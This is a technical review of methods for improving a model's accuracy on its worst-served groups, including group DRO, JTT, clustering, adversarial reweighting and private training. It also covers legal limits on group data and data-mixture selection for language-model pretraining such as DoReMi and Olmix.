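Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the hospitals or cameras in the training data. Concentrating on the hardest of those cameras may teach the model mainly about that camera's peculiarities. When there are hundreds of locations and some have few photographs, the estimate of which location is worst will also be noisy.

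MEDRO outperformed group DRO on all three tasks, with 87.8% on Camelyon17, 31.5 on iWildCam and a worst-group correlation of 0.49 on PovertyMap. Its lead over ERM on iWildCam was only half a point, less than the variation between runs. For Camelyon17, Jeong and colleagues started from a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. The closest comparison is therefore an ERM network with the same pretraining, which scored 84.2%, 3.6 points less than MEDRO.

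### Do larger models and more data close the gap?

Many developers hope that larger pretrained models and bigger datasets will improve accuracy for every group, making special objectives unnecessary. The Camelyon17 results give this view some support. Pretraining on ImageNet raised ERM's accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 84.2% and reduced the variation between runs from 7.2 points to 2.1. Group DRO didn't improve on ERM on this dataset. But these figures are for average accuracy at one hospital, not accuracy on the worst group.

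Pretraining does not close the worst-group gap by itself. The ResNet50 networks that Idrissi et al. and Jeong et al. used on CelebA were also pretrained on ImageNet, and BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. On SubpopBench, pretrained ERM networks still trailed reweighting by 3 to 27 points on CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments, CheXpert and MetaShift.

More data of the same kind may not help much either. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images show blond men. Doubling the dataset would double both numbers and leave the shortcut just as reliable. Subsampling achieved higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all four of Idrissi and colleagues' datasets, even though it discarded more than 80% of the data. They therefore question the usual advice to collect more data, at least when the aim is to improve the worst group. They also acknowledge that the benchmarks may be too easy, or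 that reweighting may make poor use of the extra examples.

The theoretical argument for scale is that a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would reach the lowest possible error for every kind of image, so it would recognise a waterbird on land whenever the picture shows enough of the bird. Some of the gap would remain in ambiguous cases. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds appear in front of water. If a bird there is too blurred to identify, the guess most likely to be right is "waterbird", which is wrong for every landbird. More data with the same proportions would only reinforce this guess. Balancing the groups changes the best guess because the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

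A better model should therefore shrink the gap by leaving fewer cases ambiguous, but a larger one can more easily memorise rare examples instead of learning from them. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger at today's scale, because ResNet50, DenseNet-121 (the network for Camelyon17) and BERT are tiny compared with the leading models of 2026. A fair test would hold the data and tuning fixed, increase the model's size, and report each group's accuracy at every size.

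### How much average accuracy does it cost?

In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison with separate tuning, group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points below ERM's on Waterbirds, 2.0 points below on CelebA and 1.4 points below on MultiNLI. These drops are small compared with the gains for the worst group, but ERM made few errors to begin with, so on Waterbirds the average error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%.

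Balancing by reweighting also lowered average accuracy, by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.6 on MultiNLI. On CelebA, group DRO lowered it by the same amount but raised worst-group accuracy by 5.6 points more. On Waterbirds, reweighting lost about half as much average accuracy as group DRO and achieved most of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so their study doesn't show how subsampling affects average accuracy, although a method that discards 95% of the training data could well lower it more than reweighting does.

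A developer can also choose how much average accuracy to give up for better worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, with a strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Without the adjustment, group DRO's average was only 0.7 points below the best ERM average of 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was still far higher than that of ERM with standard settings.

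Accuracy percentages don't show how many people gain or lose when groups differ greatly in size. Suppose that blond men are ERM's worst group on CelebA and make up 0.85% of test images, as they do of training images. Then 85 of every 10,000 test images show blond men. Raising accuracy on these images from ERM's 47.8% to group DRO's 88.9% means about 35 fewer errors, but the fall in average accuracy means about 235 more errors on the rest. Group DRO therefore reduces total harm only if an error on a blond man is nearly seven times as bad as an error on someone else. If all errors are equally bad, it reduces total harm only when blond men make up more than about 5.5% of the images the model is used on.

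## What can be done when the groups are unknown or may not be recorded?

Group DRO compares the average losses of different groups, so it needs a group label for every training example. Labeling Waterbirds took no extra work because the researchers added the backgrounds themselves. With online comments, an annotator has to read each one and note every religion or gender it mentions. A lender may be forbidden to ask applicants which group they belong to, and a hospital may not know which groups to record.

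Several methods try to do without group labels by using information about how an ordinary model behaves. Most of them still use group labels, but only in the validation set.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors of one model to decide what a second should concentrate on. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a model by ERM, but stop early, before it can fit every example.
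2. List the training examples that it gets wrong. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each of these examples appears many times and every other example appears once.
4. Train the final model on the new set by ERM.

JTT relies on a model learning the shortcut first and memorising the exceptions later. The first model makes too many kinds of error if its training stops too soon, and hardly any if it trains for too long. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse outside that range.

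The error set is a crude guess at the groups. On Waterbirds it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19% of the set, which implies a total of about 257 images. If each image in the set appears 50 times, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to about 14% of the training data.

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which the shortcut classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, but replacing every image in the full error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by roughly rebalancing the groups, and it matters little which images it picks from each.

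The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains two models side by side and deliberately biases the first towards easy examples. Only group DRO used group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
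| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On MultiNLI it closed only about half the gap. The worst group there made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set, and many of the first model's mistakes were unrelated to negation words. On CivilComments JTT closed nearly all of the gap, but Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well as group DRO on that dataset. JTT can also lower average accuracy more than group DRO does. On CelebA its average accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 92.9% for group DRO and 95.6% for ERM.

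CVaR training doesn't need group labels either, but it gained much less than JTT. This may be because it picks its high-loss examples again at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among those examples varied between 1% and 10% during training. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by making JTT recompute its error set during the final training. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 72.1% with one every 20. With updates every 30 or 50 passes, it was 86.8% and 88.6%, no worse than with a fixed set. They don't have a theory of why a fixed set works better.

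### The labels that remain in the validation set

Every result in that table depends on group labels in the validation data, as the best ERM results did in the tests by Idrissi and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are below those for ERM with labelled validation data. CVaR and Learning from Failure also fell sharply. Selecting by average accuracy tends to favour weak penalties and long training, and these methods stop working under those conditions.

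A small set of group labels may be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images worked as well as the full validation set. Developers can usually obtain a thousand labels, but someone has to suspect that the model relies on the background, or on negation words, before anyone can label them.

Guessing the validation labels is riskier than guessing the training labels, because wrong validation labels can lead to choosing a bad model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives an example from an image dataset called Follicles. With true labels for the misleading feature, validation accuracy was only loosely related to test accuracy, but the model that did best in validation also did best in testing. The researchers then used labels inferred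 by SpRAy, a technique that clusters maps of the pixels a model relied on. With these labels, choosing by validation accuracy was about as good as picking a model at random. SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the one the researchers were testing for, but they had no labels to check this.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a method that uses no group labels at any stage. It works on a fully trained network, whose losses no longer distinguish the rare examples from the rest. Kumar reasons that the network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as the background, and fits each exception individually, which makes its predictions for the exceptions fragile. The method applies a fixed perturbation to every training image and collects those whose predicted class changes. This takes two predictions per image and avoids having to choose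 when to stop training a first model. Rebalancing with the collected images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups. Waterbirds suits the method because one strong shortcut explains most of the errors. On a dataset like MultiNLI, a prediction might be fragile for many other reasons.

### Finding hidden groups by clustering

A developer can also try to recover the groups and then run group DRO on them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called GEORGE. It trains a network by ERM, compresses the network's features (the inputs to its last layer) to a few dimensions, and uses them to cluster the examples within each class. The waterbirds might split into one cluster on water and another on land. Group DRO then treats the clusters as groups, and the developer chooses the stopping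 point by accuracy on the worst cluster of the validation set, so no stage uses true group labels.

Standard clustering tends to miss small clusters, which are often the ones that matter here. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary, then discards the splits that look spurious, based on whether examples lie closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

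The method assumes that hidden groups occupy different regions of the feature space. Sohoni and colleagues argue that a large gap in accuracy between two groups within a class implies that their features differ, because the last layer receives only the features and would be equally accurate on both groups if those were identical. They also prove that, as the data grow, training with estimated groups approaches the best worst-group loss at the same rate as training with the true groups, provided that every group has its own bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the developer knows the right feature space. These conditions may not hold for a real network, and two groups can differ without forming clusters that an algorithm would find.

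GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, but group DRO with true group labels reached 89.3% on CelebA. The CelebA cluster that best matched blond men contained most of them, but they made up only about 14% of it. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from BiT, a large pretrained image network, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But BiT's features gave worse results than the original ones on the other datasets, and a developer without group labels has no reliable way to tell which features to use.

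Clustering may be more useful for finding a problem than for fixing it. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, an ordinary network had an AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.957. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The AUC was 0.922 on images without a patch and 0.875 on those that had needed a biopsy. In 70% of runs, GEORGE put most of the biopsy cases into a cluster of their own without being given that category, but training on the clusters did not clearly improve results. Worst-cluster accuracy can also overstate accuracy on the true worst group. For the ERM network on CelebA, worst-cluster accuracy was 56.7% and true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%, though the cluster figure was still a far better warning than the overall accuracy of 95.7%.

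### An adversary that learns the weights

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) never assigns examples to groups. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models against each other. The learner does the task, and the adversary looks at each example's input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ and outputs a score $f(x_i,y_i)$ between 0 and 1. The example's weight is

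$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n f(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The adversary adjusts $f$ to raise the learner's weighted loss, and the learner adjusts its parameters to reduce it. If four examples have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights are 4, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33. The 1 in the formula gives every example a weight of at least 1, and dividing by the sum prevents the adversary from raising all the weights without limit.

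CVaR can pick out any example with a high loss, but ARL's adversary can only raise the weight of regions it can describe in terms of inputs and labels. In these experiments the adversary was a linear model. It can single out older women with a positive label if the learner fails on them, but not people an annotator has mislabelled at random, because no simple rule separates them from their neighbours. A more flexible adversary could describe smaller regions but would also start to raise the weight of individual outliers.

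Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the Adult (income), LSAC (law-school admission) and COMPAS (reoffending) datasets, and chose all of ARL's settings by overall AUC. The table gives the lowest AUC of any group. DRO here means a method that protects every possible group above a given size. Reweighting had access to the true groups.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO | Reweighting by true group | ARL |
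|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.658 |

ARL did best on Adult and LSAC, by small margins, and its overall AUC on both also rose by about a point, so the usual trade-off didn't appear. On COMPAS it did slightly worse than ERM. One proposed reason is that the remaining features in COMPAS carry little information about the groups. A linear model could predict race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of the largest group, since guessing "white" every time scores well in a mostly white dataset. The other proposed reason is that COMPAS has unreliable labels. In a test on Adult with labels flipped at random, ARL got worse as the errors increased, though DRO fell much further once more than a fifth of the labels were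 wrong.

Developers who use ARL because they aren't allowed to record race also can't check whether it helped any racial group. Lahoti and colleagues could check only because their test data included race and sex.

### Training on the wrong groups

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when group labels are available, the obvious choice of training on the groups whose results look unequal can fail. It starts from a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex hadn't helped. Researchers later found that men and women in the data differed in how often they had chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. Once they balanced the test images for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

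Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In their version of CheXpert, the model detects fluid around the lungs, a pacemaker is the misleading feature, and sex is the attribute on which a hospital might notice a disparity. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other in the training data, but is unrelated to the diagnosis in the test data. They trained 306 models, using group DRO, resampling and two methods that change the network itself, with up to 15 ways of dividing the data into groups.

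The next table gives results for the attribute that stands in for sex, averaged over the four datasets and over group DRO and resampling. All rows use the same two groups for evaluation and differ only in the groups used for training.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
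| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training with groups defined by sex did no better for the disadvantaged sex than training with random groups, and both did slightly worse than ERM. Balancing the sexes changes nothing because they are already equally common. Group DRO can shift weight to the sex with the higher loss, but even if it trained on that sex alone, the pacemaker would still predict the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time. Weighting the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis can remove the shortcut, unlike any weighting of men against women, because it can make patients with a pacemaker equally likely to be ill or well.

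Alloula and colleagues measure this by computing, for each grouping, how close reweighting can bring the training data to the test data, in KL divergence. The divergence is 0.527 before reweighting, and groups based on sex don't reduce it. Groups based on pacemaker and diagnosis reduce it to 0.113, and groups based on all three attributes reduce it to 0. The correlation between this distance and test performance was strong in every dataset, between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. A developer can't calculate the distance in practice, because that requires knowing how the future data will differ, but can work out by hand which reweighting would remove the suspected shortcut.

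Imprecise labels did less harm than irrelevant ones. Performance began to decline when more than 10% of the pacemaker-and-diagnosis labels were wrong, but group DRO and resampling still beat ERM. Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference. JTT does not train on group labels, but its success also depended on which groups the researchers used to choose its settings. These results concern spurious correlations that the researchers had planted. If a model does badly on women because the data include too few of them, collecting more images of women or reweighting the existing ones may well be the right response.

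### Failures that an average conceals

If the groups a model serves poorly are unknown, improving its overall accuracy may not help them. Models that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on new data, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern often results from averaging.

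Suppose model X was more accurate than model Y at one hospital, and both are moved to another. On 80% of the new hospital's patients, X is right 92% of the time and Y 80%. On the other 20%, X is right 50% of the time and Y 70%. X is still more accurate overall, at 83.6% to 78%, so the ranking from the first hospital appears to hold, but one patient in five would be better off with Y.

Their method, OODSelect, searches for such patients. According to MIT's own account (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*), Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, recorded their accuracy there, and applied them to data from another. OODSelect then looks for a subset of the new data on which the models that did best in the first setting do worst. The researchers separated out cases that are hard for every model, because those cases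 aren't evidence of shortcuts. The method doesn't require group labels, but it does require correct answers for the new data and a great many models.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Chest X-ray models with better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A search through enough subsets will always find some that reverse the ranking by chance, so it matters that the members of each subset Salaudeen and colleagues found have something recognisable in common. A hospital with one or two models can't run this search itself, but it can test its models on subsets the researchers have released, or break down its results by condition as well as by age and sex.

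### Legal limits on group data

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and, under conditions set by law, scientific research. Sex and age are not on the list, but they are still personal data, so processing them requires a lawful basis. Choosing a more useful group than ethnicity doesn't necessarily avoid Article 9, because a record that someone has a pacemaker, for example, is health data. Inferring people's groups doesn't necessarily avoid it either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article covers data from which someone's sexual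 orientation can be deduced, and the same reasoning probably applies to ethnicity inferred from names.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. They could process these special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, were insufficient. The provider must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion complicates group DRO, which needs the labels again each time the model is retrained. As label-free methods improve, it also becomes harder to show that the labels are necessary.

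The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which would extend the permission to deployers and to AI systems outside the high-risk category, and require the processing to be "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary". Parliament and the Council may have changed those terms before adoption, so developers should rely on the consolidated Act, not the proposal or the 2024 text.

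American rules differ by sector. In consumer credit, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Lahoti and colleagues note that the exceptions mostly concern testing for compliance with fair-lending rules, so they suit disaggregated evaluation better than training.

Where an employer does hold the labels, it must consider disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A hiring model that takes race as an input is the clear case. A model trained by group DRO does not use race when it scores applicants, so two people with identical files get identical scores, but the employer chose that model over others because of its results for each race. Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam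 for firefighters after seeing how they differed by race, and the Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. But it also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model looks more like designing a test, while replacing a model after seeing whom it rejected looks more like what New Haven did. In 1991, Congress banned adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex in employment tests. That ban threatens separate thresholds for each group more directly than it threatens weights used in training. None of these rules mentions such weights, so it remains unclear whether an employer may use them.

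### Why private training undoes group weights

An organisation that lawfully holds the labels may still want to ensure that the finished model doesn't leak anyone's data. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee. Replacing one person's record with another can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the factor is about 2.7.

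The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, shortens (clips) each example's gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum. Clipping limits how much one person can influence the model, so it works against group weights, which are meant to increase that influence. Suppose the maximum length is 1 and every gradient has length 0.8. If group DRO gives a minority example ten times the weight, its gradient grows to 8 and clipping cuts it back to 1, so the example counts only 1.25 times as much as before. Raising the maximum to 8 would preserve the weight, but the noise would have to grow eightfold to keep the same privacy guarantee.

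*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) applies the weights by drawing more examples from the worst groups. This weakens privacy for people in those groups, because someone who appears in more batches has more chances to affect the model. The paper's algorithm, ASC, therefore limits gradient length separately for each group at every step, with lower limits for groups it samples more often, so that all groups have the same privacy guarantee. It also adds noise to the group losses before using them to update the weights.

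The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent at $\varepsilon=1$. The digits dataset has few examples of the digit 8, the CelebA task here is to tell men from women, and the groups in the bank data combine fraud with age. "Weighted loss" is the simple approach in which clipping can cancel the weights.

| Method | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| Weighted loss | 62.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
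| ASC | 75.2 | 64.4 | 46.3 |

An earlier private method by Zhou and Bassily, which draws each batch from a single group, reached at most 7.5% on the digits, 34.0% on CelebA and 39.9% on bank fraud. ASC also had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, but this average counts every group equally. On bank fraud, ASC's lead over the weighted loss is within the variation between runs, and both methods misclassify more than half of their worst group, even though the task has only two classes. The comparison includes only private methods, so it doesn't show how much privacy reduces accuracy.

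Very small groups remain a problem. A fixed privacy guarantee limits a group's total influence roughly in proportion to its size, however often the algorithm samples it. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues didn't run into this limit in their experiments, where the smallest group of digits had 474 examples, but a group of 56 could. Their guarantee also protects a person's features and label but not the record of which group that person belongs to. When groups are defined by ethnicity or diagnosis, that record may be the most sensitive item in the data.

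## How do language-model developers use worst-case objectives?

A language model's training text comes from many sources, called domains, such as web pages, books, encyclopaedias and code. Before pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token, developers must choose a data mixture, the proportions in which they sample the domains. They can use group DRO to choose the mixture by treating each domain as a group. In post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, researchers have applied worst-case objectives to groups of prompts and groups of people.

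### DoReMi

In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues used group DRO on a small model to choose the mixture for a large one. They worked with the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains, in three steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters by ERM on the Pile's default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size by group DRO, and record the domain weights at every step.
3. Average the weights over the whole run, and train a model with 8 billion parameters by ERM on data sampled in those proportions.

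The second step compares domains by excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on a domain minus the reference model's loss on it. Some text is hard for any model to predict, and group DRO on plain losses would give it a large weight with little benefit. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 4.0 on chat logs and 2.5 on web pages, and the proxy has losses of 4.05 and 2.9. The proxy's loss is higher on the chat logs, but it has more left to learn from the web pages, where its excess loss is 0.40, compared with 0.05 on the chat logs. At the paper's step size, one update multiplies the weight of the web pages by 1.49 and that of the chat logs by 1.05, before rescaling. Xie and colleagues also tried favouring the domains with the highest proxy loss or those with the lowest reference loss, but neither worked as well as using excess loss.

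The algorithm compares the two models token by token and counts a token as zero if the proxy does better on it. This keeps the excess loss from going negative, but it also favours noisy domains. If the two models are equally good on average but differ at random from token to token, the tokens where the proxy does worse still add up to a positive excess loss.

The new mixture was very different from the default. The table shows some of the largest changes.

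| Domain | Default share | DoReMi's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| StackExchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture averaged 6.5 points higher on five tests than the same model trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, a reported speedup of 2.6 times. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one.

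These headline results are averages, although the method minimises a worst case. Xie and colleagues also report the loss on each domain. The highest domain loss fell by 0.25, from 1.71 to 1.46, and the average over domains fell by 0.24, from 1.64 to 1.40. DoReMi's mixture lowered the loss in all 22 domains but did little to narrow the gap between the worst domain and the rest.

The loss on ArXiv fell even though its share of the training data dropped from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text, and also few of very unpredictable text, because the best possible predictions for unpredictable text are close to those the model could make before training. If so, shifting tokens from both extremes to the domains in between lets the model learn things that help in every domain.

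### The robust model is worse than the ordinary one

DoReMi uses group DRO to train a proxy model, then discards the model and keeps only the domain weights. With 280 million parameters, the proxy beat an ordinary model in 19 of the 22 domains. With a billion parameters, it beat the ordinary model in none, and its highest domain loss was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model. A third billion-parameter model, trained by ERM on the mixture from that proxy, had a highest domain loss of 1.92. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy does worse because group DRO multiplies each domain's loss by its weight, while the final model trains on more examples from the heavily weighted domains.

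The larger proxy also produced a worse mixture. It gave the most extra weight to OpenWebText, a different collection of web pages, and the highest domain loss of the resulting 8-billion-parameter model was 1.58 instead of 1.46. This loss is still better than with the default mixture, but the difference means the mixture depends on the proxy as well as the data.

On a second dataset, with eight domains, DoReMi's first mixture did about as well as giving each domain an equal share. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference model on that mixture and repeated the process. The second mixture performed as well as one that the dataset's creators had tuned using the test tasks. DoReMi's main attraction is that it needs no test tasks to choose a mixture.

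### How DoReMi compares with simple rules

In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) reimplemented DoReMi and several other methods on the Dolma dataset, divided into 17 parts. They trained models of up to 4.1 billion parameters and tested them on code, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. They did this in two settings, one with plentiful text and one with datasets shrunk to imitate a training run of 1.6 trillion tokens, in which a model has to read small sources several times. The table gives each method's average rank over the tests at the largest scale, where 1 is the best of 15 methods.

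| Method | Plentiful text | Scarce text |
|---|---|---|
| UtiliMax, usefulness rated by a language model | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| UtiliMax, usefulness measured with proxy models | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| UniMax | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Equal shares | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Manual mixture from OLMo 1.7 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Shares in proportion to size | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| DoReMi, reference model on equal shares | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| DoReMi, reference model on proportional shares | 13.7 | 10.2 |
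| DoReMi, reference model on the manual mixture | 12.2 | 9.1 |

All three versions of DoReMi ranked in the lower half in both settings. One came last on every test when text was scarce, with an average rank of 15.0. UniMax, a simple rule from 2023, makes the shares as equal as possible without reading any source more than a fixed number of times. Wikipedia has 3.7 billion tokens in Dolma, so an equal share of a 1.6-trillion-token run would repeat it about 25 times. UniMax with a limit of two passes gives it at most 0.46% of the mixture. DoReMi's objective doesn't account for how much text a domain has, so it can't correct for this repetition.

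The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement with the 2023 results. Xie and colleagues used four question-answering tests and one in which the model completes a passage. None covers programming or mathematics, so they would not have shown any harm to those skills from DoReMi's cutting GitHub, StackExchange and ArXiv from 24% of the mixture to under 4%. Held and colleagues did test programming and mathematics. The Pile's default mixture, which takes a fifth of its tokens from ArXiv and PubMed Central, was also easy to beat on general-knowledge questions.

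Held and colleagues object to the premise as well. Earlier methods avoid assumptions about how people will use a model, but most developers do have uses in mind and benchmarks that measure them. Their own method, UtiliMax, estimates how useful each source is for each benchmark. If $U_{jt}$ is the usefulness of source $j$ for task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_j$ is the source's share, UtiliMax minimises

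$$\sqrt{\sum_t\Big(1-\sum_j w_jU_{jt}\Big)^2}+17\sum_j w_j^2,$$

with the same limit on repetition as UniMax. The first term is the distance from a mixture that is perfect for every task. Because it squares the shortfalls, it prefers shortfalls of 0.2 on two tasks to a shortfall of 0.4 on one, so it leans slightly towards the weakest task. The second term favours equal shares. It ranges from 1, when all 17 shares are equal, to 17, when one source supplies everything, while the first term can't exceed 2.5 with six tasks. UtiliMax therefore stays fairly close to UniMax. Without the second term, it did badly in at least one setting.

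The usefulness estimates can come from 17 proxy models, each trained on one source. Alternatively, a language model can read 256 documents from each source and rate how much they would help with each benchmark, which takes about 1/200 of the compute needed to train one proxy model.

### Attempts to repair DoReMi

Noise in the domain weights may be one reason for DoReMi's weak results. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes large oscillations in these weights to single-pass training, where each loss estimate comes from new text. The proxy model may therefore have to train on much of the corpus before its average domain weights settle, which takes a lot of compute.

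Orlovic, Tonin and Cevher, in *Optimistic Online Learning for Data Mixture Optimization* (2026), change only DoReMi's weight update. They replace the current excess losses with a linear prediction from the last two estimates. If a domain's excess loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the prediction is 0.3, so the weight reacts sooner to a domain that is already improving. They report more stable and accurate mixtures than DoReMi's on the Pile and on SlimPajama, another public collection. This comparison with DoReMi doesn't show whether the repaired method beats UniMax.

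### Predicting performance from the mixture

The usual alternative is to train many small models on different mixtures and predict which mixture will work best. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version that the Allen Institute for AI used in developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. Train a "swarm" of proxy models with 30 million parameters each, every one on a different mixture.
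2. Measure each proxy on a set of tasks, and fit a formula for each task that predicts performance from the mixture.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average over the tasks.

The measure of performance is bits per byte, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. For task $i$ and mixture $p$, the formula is $\hat f_i(p)=c_i+\exp(A_i\cdot p)$, where the proxy results determine the number $c_i$ and the vector $A_i$. The last step then solves

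$$\min_p\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat f_i(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p,p_0)\quad\text{with}\quad p_j\le\frac{kN_j}{R}\;\text{for every domain }j.$$

Here $p_0$ is the mixture that weights each domain in proportion to its size, $N_j$ is the number of tokens in domain $j$, $R$ is the length of the training run, and $k$ is the maximum number of passes over a domain. The objective averages over tasks and has no worst-case term. The KL divergence keeps the chosen mixture close to $p_0$, because the predictions are less reliable far from ordinary mixtures. In the experiments, the mixture with the best predicted average did not produce the best model, and a penalty with $\lambda=0.05$ gave better results.

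Chen and colleagues recommend at least three proxy runs per domain plus three more, or 75 runs for 24 domains. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 75 runs take about 7% of the compute used to train the billion-parameter models in their experiments, similar to DoReMi's overhead. The proxies' ranking of mixtures had a correlation of about 0.90 with the billion-parameter models' ranking when the proxies had 30 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had one million.

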